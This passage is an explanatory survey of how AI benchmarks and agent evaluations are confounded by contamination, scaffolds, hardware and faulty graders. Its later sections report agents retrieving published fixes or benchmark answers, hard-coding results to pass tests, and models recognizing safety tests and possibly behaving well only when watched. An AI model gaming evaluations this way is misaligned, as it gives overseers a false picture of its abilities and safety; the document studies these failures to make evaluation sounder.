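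Rewording hardly affects the strongest models on harder mathematics either. In *MathRobust-LV* (2025), GPT-5 scored 97.7% on 130 competition problems and 96.9% on 520 reworded versions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 96.1% and 96.3%. Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet each lost 3.3 points, but with only 130 original problems, the standard error of their scores on those problems was nearly 4 points. A small model with about 1.8 billion parameters lost 9.6 points. Typing errors may lower scores more than rewording does, as they did in the tests by Romanou and colleagues.

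The GSM1k result for the leading models of 2024 therefore still looks right. Strong models can solve new versions of easy problems, and the small drops in score that remain are easy to confuse with the effect of slightly harder problems. But Kelly and colleagues found that even the models of late 2026 fail on individual versions of easy problems.

### Contamination or weak generalization?

A model may do worse on new questions because it had memorized the old ones, or because it generalizes weakly, having learned a method that works only on problems that closely resemble its training data. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) describes a case between the two, in which a model has never seen the test questions but has practised on thousands like them. The model may then solve the next one by doing little more than completing a familiar pattern.

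A gap between scores on old and new questions isn't enough to identify its cause. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that the gap between GSM8K and GSM1k scores is equally consistent with memorization, imperfect matching of the two sets, and overfitting to the style of GSM8K. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, reaches a similar conclusion.

A control model that can't have seen either set of questions helps show how much of a drop in score comes from the new questions being harder. Suppose the model under test falls from 90% to 80% on the new questions, and the control falls from 70% to 62%. If added difficulty lowers both scores by the same number of points, it accounts for 8 of the 10 points, and memorization or overfitting could explain the other 2. If the control's score doesn't fall, they could explain all 10. The control has to be good enough at the task that its score has room to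 fall, which rules out most old models.

The cleanest method, which requires planning, is to write twice as many questions as the benchmark needs, split them at random, publish one half and hide the other for several years. The two halves differ in difficulty only by chance, so a larger gap between a model's scores on them can only come from exposure to the published half. Recht and colleagues wanted such a hidden half for ImageNet but knew of none. Even this method can't show whether a model memorized the answers or was tuned to do well on the published half.

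Other methods look for traces of the questions in the model itself. One of them, CoDeC, which *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses to check its datasets, compares the probability that a model gives to an item *x* with and without other examples in front of it:

Δ(*x*) = log *p*(*x* with examples) − log *p*(*x* alone)

Examples from the same dataset usually make unfamiliar text easier to predict. If they make it harder (Δ below zero), the model was probably trained on that text. The contamination score is the share of items with Δ below zero. The method needs the model's token probabilities, which many companies don't provide.

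A tester can hide one option of a multiple-choice question and ask the model to supply it. A model that reproduces a wrong option word for word has probably seen the question. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all correctly guessed far fewer of the missing options on newly generated questions than on public benchmarks. Some options follow an obvious pattern, though, so a correct guess doesn't always mean the model has seen the question.

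Evidence that a model saw a benchmark during training doesn't establish how much that raised its score. *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026) estimated contamination on a set of tax-law questions at about 90% for Gemini 3 Pro and 30% for GPT-4.1. Gemini 3 Pro was also more accurate, at 94.9% against 85.7%, but it is a newer and stronger model, so it would probably have scored higher even without contamination.

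Relative drops can also mislead when starting scores differ. *BenchChecker* (2026) reports drops in the success rates of leading entries of up to 11.8% on SWE-bench Verified and up to 55.9% on Multi-SWE-bench, which covers other programming languages, and attributes them to contamination. The average drop on Multi-SWE-bench was about 20% for easy bugs and 40% for medium ones, from which *BenchChecker* infers that models rely more on memory when bugs are harder. Part of this pattern could instead come from lower starting success rates on harder bugs, since a 5-point loss is a 10% drop from a success rate of 50% but a 50% drop from 10%.

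Researchers can measure the effect of contamination directly by training the same model with and without the test questions. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports controlled contamination experiments with the MATH benchmark. Its largest model had 344 million parameters, far fewer than leading models have, and the paper warns against applying its exact thresholds to much larger models.

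None of these methods addresses a model looking up answers during the test, which can happen even with new questions.

### Random changes and deliberate searches

A single template can produce many thousands of versions of a problem. GSM-Symbolic samples 50 of them at random, which gives an estimate of a model's average performance but can easily miss rare failures. If a model fails on one version in a hundred, 50 random versions have only a 39% chance of including a failure. If it fails on one in a thousand, the chance is 5%.

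In *LPDS*, Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026) search for versions of a problem that a model gets wrong, rather than sampling versions at random. They collect 200 correct answers that the model gave to versions of the same problem and record its internal activations while it wrote them. The further the model's activations on a new version are from the recorded ones, the more likely it is to answer wrongly. The search changes one name or number at a time, keeps the versions with the largest distances, and repeats from those. In tests on seven open models with problems from school mathematics, finance and engineering, it found drops in accuracy up to five times as large as random sampling did.

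Every version the search finds obeys the template's rules, so the logic and the answer key stay correct. But the search can choose awkward numbers, so some of the extra failures may be arithmetic errors. The result also doesn't measure how often the model would fail in ordinary use, because users don't normally look for the worst possible numbers.

As with changes of setting, the average is the better guide to ordinary use, and the worst case matters if a single failure would be very harmful or if someone is trying to cause failures. For example, in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI compared the safeguards of four leading models by how much it would cost an attacker to defeat them reliably.

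A longer search can only find equal or larger drops, so a tester who reports a worst case should say how many versions the search tried and use the same number for each model. Mondorf and colleagues' method also requires access to a model's internal activations, so it can't be used on most commercial models.

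## Testing agents: the software and machine around the model

A multiple-choice test usually calls the model once per question. An agent may call its model hundreds of times on one task, and the scaffold controls what happens between calls. After 40 steps of a bug repair from SWE-bench Verified, for example, the full record of opened files, commands and error messages may be too long to send to the model again. One scaffold cuts off the oldest steps, and another summarizes the record. If the summary leaves out the name of the failing test, the model has to find it again or guess.

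The scaffold also determines which tools the model can use and what information it receives when a tool fails. After a timeout, the scaffold may repeat the command, pass the raw error to the model or end the run. It also limits steps and tokens, and may require the agent to run the tests before submitting a repair.

METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, discusses two very different scaffolds in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026). ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. Triframe has one copy of the model suggest a strategy before every step, several copies propose actions and several more rate the proposals. It then carries out only the top-rated action. A model that fails a task under ReAct may solve it under Triframe, so any comparison of models has to account for the scaffold.

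### Two designs for comparing models

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* accepts two designs for comparing models as agents. The tester can run every model with the same scaffold, or run every model with each of several scaffolds and report the result for every combination.

Testing models with a single scaffold takes fewer runs than testing them with several, but it only shows which model does best with that scaffold. The testing company Vals AI used this design on SWE-bench Verified, with a simple scaffold called mini-SWE-agent. Its *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that the top three models scored 97.0%, 96.4% and 96.2% as of September 1, 2026. The models shared a scaffold, so scaffold differences can't explain their order, but chance can, because a score of 97% on 500 tasks has a standard error of about 0.8 points.

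A grid also shows whether the models' ranking depends on the scaffold. It takes many more runs. For example, five models and four scaffolds make 20 combinations before any repeats. The smallest useful grid has two models and two scaffolds, and keeps the tasks, scoring, and step and time limits constant.

Developers often test their models in their own scaffolds instead. This helps a buyer choose between two products, but it can't show whether a better score comes from the model or the scaffold. Epoch AI recommends a standard scaffold for comparing models, and a leading product such as Anthropic's Claude Code for measuring how much agents can do. It warns that customizing the scaffold for each model risks tuning the scaffold to the benchmark.

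### Splitting the variance

Suppose two models take the same test under two scaffolds, with these scores:

| | Scaffold A | Scaffold B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 46 | 55 | 50.5 |
| Model 2 | 50 | 49 | 49.5 |
| **Mean** | 48 | 52 | 50 |

The variance of the four scores is 10.5, and it splits exactly into three parts:

- **Model: 0.25.** Each model's mean is 0.5 points from the overall mean, and 0.5² is 0.25.
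- **Scaffold: 4.** Each scaffold's mean is 2 points from the overall mean, and 2² is 4.
- **Interaction: 6.25.** If the two effects simply added up, model 1 would score 50 + 0.5 − 2, or 48.5, with scaffold A. It scores 46, which is 2.5 points lower. The other three scores are also 2.5 points away from their sums, and 2.5² is 6.25.

The scaffold part can't change the order of the models, because it raises or lowers both scores by the same amount, but the interaction can. On average, model 1 leads by 1 point. The interaction takes 5 points off that lead under scaffold A and adds 5 under scaffold B, so model 1 trails by 4 points under A and leads by 6 under B. In a grid of this size, the order reverses exactly when the interaction part is larger than the model part.

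Random variation between runs can look like an interaction. If each of the four scores had a run-to-run standard error of 5 points, chance alone would produce an interaction part of 6.25 on average. A grid with one run per combination is therefore weak evidence of a reversal unless the differences are large.

### How much scaffolds change scores

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks, in 21,730 attempts that cost about $40,000. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, a random sample of 50 tasks, they compared SWE-Agent, a scaffold built to repair code, with their own generalist scaffold. SWE-Agent did better in 11 of 12 comparisons. On CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers from the papers' code and data, a specialized scaffold did better in nine of 12. The generalist scaffold was cheaper in 20 of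 these 24 comparisons.

On the 50 coding tasks, some models scored much lower with the generalist than with SWE-Agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 68% to 34%, GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12%, and o4-mini lost 48 points. Most of the scores come from a single run, but chance can't plausibly account for gaps this large. An incompatibility between the model and the scaffold might explain the largest ones. On the leaderboard's page for *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, o3's two entries are 46% and 0%, and GPT-4.1's are 44% and 2%. A model that can fix nearly half of the bugs under one scaffold and none under another is probably incompatible with the second in some way, such as replying in a format that the scaffold can't use.

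Different scaffolds also suited different models. On Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, Claude models did better with the Browser-Use scaffold and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct. Kapoor and colleagues also mention that Claude Sonnet 4 with Browser-Use cost $1,577 to run on this benchmark, while GPT-5 with SeeAct cost $171 and scored within two points of it. Because the models differed too, the scaffold is only one possible cause of this ninefold difference in cost.

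CORE-Bench Hard later provided a clear reversal. In December 2025, the leaderboard's team reported in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that switching from its own scaffold, CORE-Agent, to Claude Code nearly doubled the score of Claude Opus 4.5. The table combines its figures with those on the leaderboard's *Claude Code* page, before the team corrected some grading errors:

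| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |

Opus 4.1 ranked first with CORE-Agent and last with Claude Code. It solved four fewer of the 45 tasks with Claude Code, which could be chance, but Opus 4.5 solved 16 more and would have overtaken it even without that drop. The model accounts for about 32% of the variance in the eight scores, the scaffold for about 31%, and the interaction between the two for about 37%.

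The team was unsure of the cause. Anthropic may have tuned the newer models to work well with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which helped earlier models, may hinder stronger ones. Either explanation is a problem for a leaderboard that relies on standard scaffolds, and the team had assumed that models and scaffolds were only loosely linked. The team has since stopped adding new models to the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* to focus on measuring reliability.

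Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold on SWE-bench Verified shifted scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, which are smaller gaps than most of these. It says scaffolds have a larger effect on weaker models.

Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessOpt-Bench*, studied how well models can improve scaffolds. For context, they also ran five existing scaffolds without modification, using one fixed model per benchmark:

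| Benchmark | OpenCode | Goose | OpenHands | mini-SWE-agent | Terminus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeQA (business documents) | 73% | 51% | 71% | 73% | 69% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (research questions) | 43% | 62% | 66% | 70% | 44% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command line) | 61% | 43% | 39% | 36% | 33% |
| GAIA (general assistance) | 47% | 21% | 51% | 17% | 20% |

Each figure is an average of three rounds, and most have a standard error across rounds of 3 points or less. Mini-SWE-agent came first on OfficeQA by a narrow margin and on BrowseComp-Plus by a clear one, but it came last on GAIA, so a standard scaffold that works well on one benchmark can be a poor choice for another. Some low scores may reflect slowness, because a run that timed out counted as zero.

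METR, on the other hand, found no benefit from switching to specialized coding products. It compared Claude Opus 4.5 under ReAct and Claude Code, and GPT-5 under Triframe and OpenAI's Codex. It measured the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take on tasks that the agent completes half the time. When METR resampled its results, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of samples, which is a tie, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed the result.

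METR points out that people usually work interactively with these products, while its agents ran without a user. GPT-5 under Codex sometimes finished by offering further help, even though nobody could reply.

Claude Code raised Opus 4.5's score by 36 points compared with CORE-Agent, but made no measurable difference compared with ReAct. The two comparisons used different tasks, so their results aren't strictly comparable. Plausibly, replacing an unsuitable scaffold helps a lot, while switching between two good ones helps little.

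### Do scaffolds matter more than models?

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* argues that on long tasks, for models of similar ability, the scaffold often affects the score at least as much as the model does. Its theoretical argument is that a model receives only what the scaffold passes to it and retains nothing between calls, so recovery from errors depends on the scaffold. This conclusion is too strong, because recovery also depends on the model. The scaffold delivers the error message, but the model generates the response, and a better model may well generate a better one.

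The paper's own experiment, which is more useful, tested three models with three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, running each combination twice. The minimal scaffold sent the model its whole history and never retried a failed tool. The improved one summarized old steps, offered fewer tools and retried after some failures. The full one also checked the agent's work after each step and could return to an earlier state if something went wrong.

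| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

The paper reports an average variance of 18.5 between scaffolds and 2.4 between models, a ratio of 7.8. Both averages include the interaction between scaffold and model. Separating it out, as in the invented grid, gives variances of 16.7 for the scaffold, 0.6 for the model and 1.8 for the interaction.

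In the logs, agents using the minimal scaffold often found a plausible repair but ran out of steps or lost track of earlier information. The full scaffold caught repairs that fixed the reported bug but broke something else. These differences may explain why the better scaffolds helped.

One reason the model part is small is that the researchers chose three models within 0.8 points of each other on a coding leaderboard. Adding a fourth model that scored 20 points below the average under every scaffold would raise the model part from 0.6 to about 75 and leave the scaffold part at 16.7. The paper limits its claim to comparable models, which makes the claim nearly true by definition, since almost anything will vary more than models chosen for their similarity. The best defence of this choice is that leaderboard readers mostly compare models with similar scores.

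The minimal scaffold is also weaker than most testers would choose. Excluding it lowers the scaffold part to 6.7 and raises the interaction to 2.3, while the model part is 0.3. The scaffold still has a larger effect than the other two combined, but by a smaller margin.

The paper reports six reversals of rank in nine comparisons, but three of them depend on a lead of half a point, or one success in 200 attempts. The two runs of each combination never differed by more than one task. This would suggest that chance matters little here, but such close agreement is surprising for agents. Two runs of Claude Opus 4.1 with the same scaffold scored 54% and 68% on the 50 tasks of SWE-bench Verified Mini.

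Much of the paper's other evidence comes from companies that sell scaffolds or parts of them. For example, Morph reports that adding WarpGrep, a search tool it sells, reversed the order of two models on SWE-bench Pro, a harder coding benchmark. The paper also compares a 4.9-point spread among the six leading models on that benchmark with a 9.5-point gap between two scaffolds for Claude Opus 4.5. But the top six models in a ranking are bound to have similar scores. The table in Morph's *SWE-Bench Pro* also lists GPT-5.2 at 29.9%, and including it would widen the spread to 16 points. Even leaderboards that call themselves standardized may mix scaffolds. According to Morph, four of the entries on Scale AI's private SWE-bench Pro leaderboard in September 2026 used mini-SWE-agent, while the rest used an older scaffold.

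The share of variance due to scaffolds therefore depends on which models and scaffolds are tested. The evidence supports the narrower claim that an unsuitable scaffold can lower a model's score by more than the gap between the leading models.

### The machine the agent runs on

Two testers can use the same model and scaffold and get different scores because their agents run on different computers. Anthropic noticed this when its results on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard and up to 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors. It investigated the cause in *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026).

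Terminal-Bench specifies how much memory and processing power each task should have. The software that runs the tasks needs both a guaranteed amount and a limit at which it shuts the task down. Anthropic had set both to the specified amount, so a brief spike in memory use could end a run. The official leaderboard's provider let tasks temporarily exceed the specification.

Anthropic then ran the benchmark in six configurations, from strict limits to no limits at all, with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks:

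| Resources | Infrastructure errors | Change in score from strict limits |
|---|---|---|
| Strict limits | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the specification | 2.1% | Within chance error |
| No limits | 0.5% | About +6 points |

Up to three times the specified resources, the extra memory prevented crashes but hardly raised the score, because most of the agents that crashed would have failed anyway. Above that level, the score rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6 points. Preventing crashes can therefore explain at most 1.6 points of the gain, and the remaining more than 2 points came from approaches that only work on a large machine.

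One task is to fit a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some AI models start by installing a large set of standard Python packages. If memory is tightly limited, the machine runs out before they have written any code of their own. Others write the mathematics from scratch, which needs much less memory. The size of the machine can therefore give one model an advantage over another, as a scaffold can.

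The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where tasks need fewer resources. Across 227 problems with ten runs each, five times the usual memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Other Claude models showed the same pattern on Terminal-Bench to varying degrees, but Anthropic hasn't tested other companies' models rigorously. Its staff also had the impression that scores changed with the time of day, perhaps because the model's service slows down when busy.

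Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both the guaranteed amount of resources and the upper limit, and set them so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than chance error. An upper limit of three times the specification met this condition for Terminal-Bench 2.0. Until testers document and match their configurations, Anthropic advises readers to doubt leads of less than 3 percentage points. Moderate differences in resources changed the score by just under 2 points in its experiment, and chance error adds to that.

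The 3-point figure is a rule of thumb based mainly on one benchmark and one company's models. A larger lead may still not reflect a real difference between models, since the most extreme configurations were 6 points apart and chance error on a small benchmark can easily exceed 3 points. If two models ran on identical machines, hardware differences are no longer a concern and the ordinary error bars apply.

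Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to prepare version 4.0 of its benchmark. The developers first ran the tasks with far more resources than they expected agents to need, then looked for a reasonable setting that didn't affect the results. Every task now has a time limit of eight hours, which leading models rarely or never reach. Version 4.0 has fewer timeouts and errors than 3.0, and most of the remaining errors are refusals or replies that exceed the model's output limit. Claude Sonnet 5 still timed out occasionally. It used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5.

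The limit is so generous that the benchmark is a weaker measure of how quickly an agent works. A company that needs repairs within ten minutes would have to look at running times as well as scores.

The developers also fixed 19 tasks and removed eight, including two they dropped because every current model they considered solved them in all five attempts. Users can tell from the new version numbers what to do with old results. If the first number changes, for example because of new tasks or different machine resources, testers have to run the agents again. If only the second changes, they can regrade the saved runs, and if only the third changes, the old scores remain valid.

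### Measuring an agent's reliability

Matching the machines makes scores more comparable, but it doesn't show how an agent behaves when the same job comes up again or something goes wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by a team at Princeton University, breaks its four dimensions of reliability down into 12 measures:

| Dimension | Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
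| | Mix of actions | Whether the runs use the same types of action |
| | Order of actions | Whether they take them in the same order |
| | Resources | Whether cost, time and number of calls stay similar |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, relative to normal accuracy |
| | Environment | Accuracy when tools use new formats, relative to normal |
| | Prompt | Accuracy on reworded instructions, relative to normal |
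| Predictability | Calibration | Whether 80% confidence means 80% success |
| | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher on solved tasks than on failed ones |
| | Brier score | The average squared gap between confidence and outcome |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks without a broken rule |
| | Harm | How serious the violations are |

The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks, using the 165 validation tasks of GAIA and 26 airline tasks from tau-bench. They left out 24 other airline tasks that contained errors. Each agent did every task five times, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it, and rated its own confidence after each task. Another language model checked for violations such as wrong refunds or changes the customer hadn't authorized.

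To test robustness to faults, the evaluation software introduces errors with a probability of 20%, including failed logins and failed tool calls. To test robustness to changes in the environment, it renames or reformats parts of the tools. For example, a flight database might return its fields in a new order, or write "Jan 15, 2025" instead of "2025-01-15". For the prompt test, GPT-4o writes five paraphrases of each instruction. Each robustness score is the agent's result under the changed conditions divided by its original result, capped at 1, so an agent that falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.9.

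For outcome consistency, the team calculates the share of successful runs *p* for each task and averages this value over the tasks:

(2*p* − 1)²

A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail. With four successes it scores 0.36, and with three it scores 0.04. Like pass^k, this measure reveals inconsistent performance that an average hides, but it scores consistent failure the same as consistent success. With enough runs, an agent that solved each task 5% of the time would score 0.81, higher than the 0.36 for an agent that solved each task 80% of the time.

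This may partly explain why smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The team attributes this to larger models knowing more ways to solve a task and therefore varying more. Comparing consistency only on tasks that both models sometimes solve could separate the two explanations.

Most models scored near the maximum on both faults and format changes. Rewording caused more trouble, and models differed widely in how much accuracy they lost. The team finds this counterintuitive, but an agent can often overcome a fault by retrying. If each call fails independently 20% of the time, one retry reduces the failure rate to 4%, and a second to 0.8%. An agent that misunderstands an instruction usually gets no signal to try again.

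### Has reliability kept pace with accuracy?

The Princeton team found that over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on tau-bench and almost none on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it consistently. They tended to choose the same types of action in each run but in a different order, and their use of time and tokens varied widely.

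Calibration and safety improved in recent models, which judge their overall chances of success more accurately and break fewer rules, although wrong charges and refunds remain the most common violation. Discrimination improved on tau-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than earlier ones. An agent that solves 70% of its tasks and reports 70% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated but doesn't discriminate between its successes and failures, so its user can't tell which results to check.

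The way the overall score is calculated makes it more likely to show slow progress. It averages consistency, robustness and predictability, and two of the three robustness measures are already near their maximum, so better models have little room to raise them. The score also rises when an agent takes the same steps every time, which matters to an auditor but not to a customer who only wants the right flight. The low outcome consistency is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on how the team combined its measures.

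The team used only one scaffold per benchmark, so these results also apply to each model and scaffold as a pair. A scaffold that retried failed calls automatically could raise any model's fault score. The newest models in the study, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are from the first half of 2026, and stronger ones have since come out.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds two dimensions, recoverability and governability, for agents that act on outside systems or keep a memory. It also warns that a difference between two agents may be an interaction between agents and tasks. One agent might be steadier at refunds and the other at rebookings, so the more reliable choice would depend on the mix of requests.

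How reliable an agent must be depends on whether someone checks its work. The Princeton team's *Key Findings* contrasts coding assistants, whose users review each suggestion, with customer-service agents that act on their own. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably the other 10% can be useful as a coding assistant, but the team considers it unacceptable as a customer-service agent.

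## Checking that a score was earned and graded correctly

Running an evaluation again does not correct some scoring errors. If the agent can open a web page that contains the fix for a bug, it can find that fix on any run. A test that rejects a correct repair will reject it every time. More runs only shrink the error bar around the wrong score. To find these faults, a tester has to read what the agent did.

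| Fault | Sign in the logs | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can reach the answer | It searches for the benchmark or the original fix, then submits a near-copy | Close the route and run the tasks again |
| The grader accepts wrong work | The run passes, but part of the request is missing or a fixed value replaces a calculation | Have an expert review a sample of passes |
| The grader rejects right work | Different models fail on the same detail, which the task never mentioned | Have an expert review a sample of failures |
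| The model recognizes the test | Its reasoning mentions graders, simulations or planted traps | Make the test more realistic and see whether the behaviour changes |

### Agents that look up the answer

Kapoor and colleagues searched the logs of 1,634 runs on three benchmarks from their Holistic Agent Leaderboard. They used Docent, a tool in which a language model searches transcripts for behaviour the user describes. On AssistantBench, which gives agents research errands on the web, they found eight cases in which an agent had located the official answer, either in the benchmark's dataset on Hugging Face or in a paper. On two science benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible-looking results directly into their code to pass the tests.

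One leak was in an agent scaffold included in tau-bench's official code. Some of the worked examples in the scaffold's prompt were items from the benchmark itself. The team discovered this only after paying for the runs, and dropped the scaffold from its analysis.

Agents may also have lost points unfairly. In the logs of roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent had met at least one obstacle in its environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. Some of those agents would have failed anyway, so the obstacles probably caused a smaller share of the failures. On AssistantBench, agents received conflicting instructions for when they couldn't find the information. The benchmark required a blank answer, while the scaffold required them to return an answer and mark it as false. Some models put their reason for abstaining in the answer field, which lowered their scores.

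Kapoor and colleagues checked a sample of the flagged runs by hand, which shows how often the tool raises a false alarm but not how often it misses a problem. To estimate the misses, a tester also has to read some runs that the tool did not flag.

### Cursor's rerun with the routes closed

Agents often looked up answers on coding benchmarks in 2026. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an investigation by Cursor, a company that sells a coding agent. Cursor had a model audit 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8, at maximum effort, on SWE-bench Pro. The auditor saw the task and the full log but not whether the run had passed. It judged that in 57% of the runs, the agent had found the published fix on the web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, the agent had found the fix in a copy of the project's later history that was still on the test machine. In 63% of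 the successful runs, the agent had retrieved the fix rather than worked it out.

Cursor then closed both routes and ran the benchmark again. Its stricter harness deletes the project's history before the agent starts and restores it for scoring. It also blocks the internet, except for a list of sites from which the agent can install software packages. Cursor did the same with SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages:

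| Model | Multilingual, routes open | Drop with routes closed | Drop on SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, maximum effort | 91.2% | 9.1 points | 14.1 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7, maximum effort | 84.8% | 4.3 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum effort | 76.3% | 0.3 | under 1 |
| GPT-5.5, extra-high effort | 77.8% | 3.4 | – |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high effort | 79.0% | 3.8 | – |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own model) | 79.2% | 7.5 | 20.7 |

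The rankings also changed among the 18 combinations of model and effort level that Cursor ran on the Multilingual benchmark. Composer 2.5 fell from ninth to last, and Opus 4.6 at maximum effort rose from 15th to eighth.

Jain thinks the drops are larger in newer models because those models are more resourceful. They can also infer from small clues that an answer exists. In one task from 2019, an agent tried to reproduce a bug with the copy of the program on the test machine. The bug didn't appear because that copy dated from after the fix. The agent concluded that someone had already fixed the bug and went looking for the fix.

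The Claude models fit this explanation, with drops of 0.3, 4.3 and 9.1 points for three successive versions. The other models fit it less well. GPT-5.5 lost no more than GPT-5.4, and Composer 2.5 lost the most on SWE-bench Pro even though Opus 4.8 is clearly the stronger model. Training probably matters as well as ability, since rewarding a model only for passing tests does not discourage lookups. The prompt matters too. Jain reports more lookups when the prompt included an instruction to keep working without stopping.

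The share of runs with a lookup greatly overstates how much lookups raise the score. Opus 4.8 passed 87.1% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks with the routes open. It had retrieved the fix in 63% of those passes, or about 55 of every 100 tasks. Closing the routes lowered its score by only 14 points. If the change affected no other tasks, the model could solve about three quarters of the tasks it had looked up without retrieving the fix.

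The drop may slightly overstate leakage, because blocking the internet also removes manuals and other legitimate help. Opus 4.6's score barely fell, so that help made little difference to it, but a newer model might make better use of it.

Cursor has a commercial interest in these results. It runs its own benchmark, CursorBench, which uses code from non-public projects, and Jain recommends benchmarks of that kind. But Cursor published a larger loss for its own model than for any competitor's on SWE-bench Pro, and it no longer treats that model's standard score there as reliable. The maintainers of SWE-bench have since removed the later history from their test machines. Cursor used older copies, so testers with current ones should see fewer lookups in that history, though models can still look things up on the web unless the tester blocks it.

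Whether looking up a published fix counts as cheating depends on the purpose of the test. A programmer should use a published fix if one exists, and a company might want to know whether an agent would find it. But most people read a SWE-bench Pro score as a measure of how well a model repairs bugs that nobody has fixed yet.

### SWE-bench Verified and its faulty tests

Graders can also mark correct work as wrong, and the history of SWE-bench Verified is the best-documented example. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, took bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects, along with the programmers' repairs. An agent writes its own repair, which is graded with tests it can't see. Some of these tests fail before the programmers' repair and pass after it, while others check that nothing else has broken. Programmers had written many of the tests to check one particular repair, so a different but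 equally good repair could fail.

OpenAI tried to solve this in 2024 by having software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers on each. It kept 500 and released them that August as SWE-bench Verified, which soon became the standard test of coding ability in announcements of new models.

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks:

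- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on a detail of the original repair. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task description never mentions, so a repair without a function of that name fails at once.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for something the task hadn't requested. One original repair had fixed three bugs, but the task described only one of them. Models often fixed that one correctly and failed the tests for the other two.
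- The remaining 5.1% had various other faults.

OpenAI considers the faulty tasks extremely difficult or impossible to pass, even for a perfect programmer. There are about 82 of them, or 16.4% of the benchmark, so an agent that passed only the others would score at most 83.6%. But in September 2026, Vals AI reported a top score of 97.0%. That model failed only 15 tasks, so if the tests hadn't changed, it passed at least 67 of the 82 faulty ones. Either many of the faults were less serious than the engineers thought, or the model had information that wasn't in the task description.

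OpenAI found evidence that models did have such information. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had classed as almost impossible. In one, the tests required a new parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had added it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task over 15 turns. All three could reproduce details of some original repairs or task descriptions, in some cases word for word, which means they had seen some of the answers in training.

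OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI carried out another audit. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. A researcher working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken, while panels of five engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The true figure could be higher, since nobody reviewed the tasks the filter didn't flag.

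The engineers and the agents disagreed most about tests weak enough to let incomplete work pass. The engineers saw this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. Weak tests raise scores and strict ones lower them, so repairing the benchmark could raise or lower models' scores.

OpenAI called for new benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models, rather than more tasks from the histories of public projects, but it didn't name a successor. The charts in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement include Terminal-Bench 4.0. Epoch AI still lists SWE-bench Verified, but labels it "Flawed" and runs only the 484 tasks it has validated on its own machines.

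### Models that recognize a test

If a model knows it is taking a safety test, the result can be meaningless, because the model may behave safely only while it is being tested, just as a driver may keep to the speed limit only because an examiner is in the car. Knowing about the test usually does little harm when the test measures skill.

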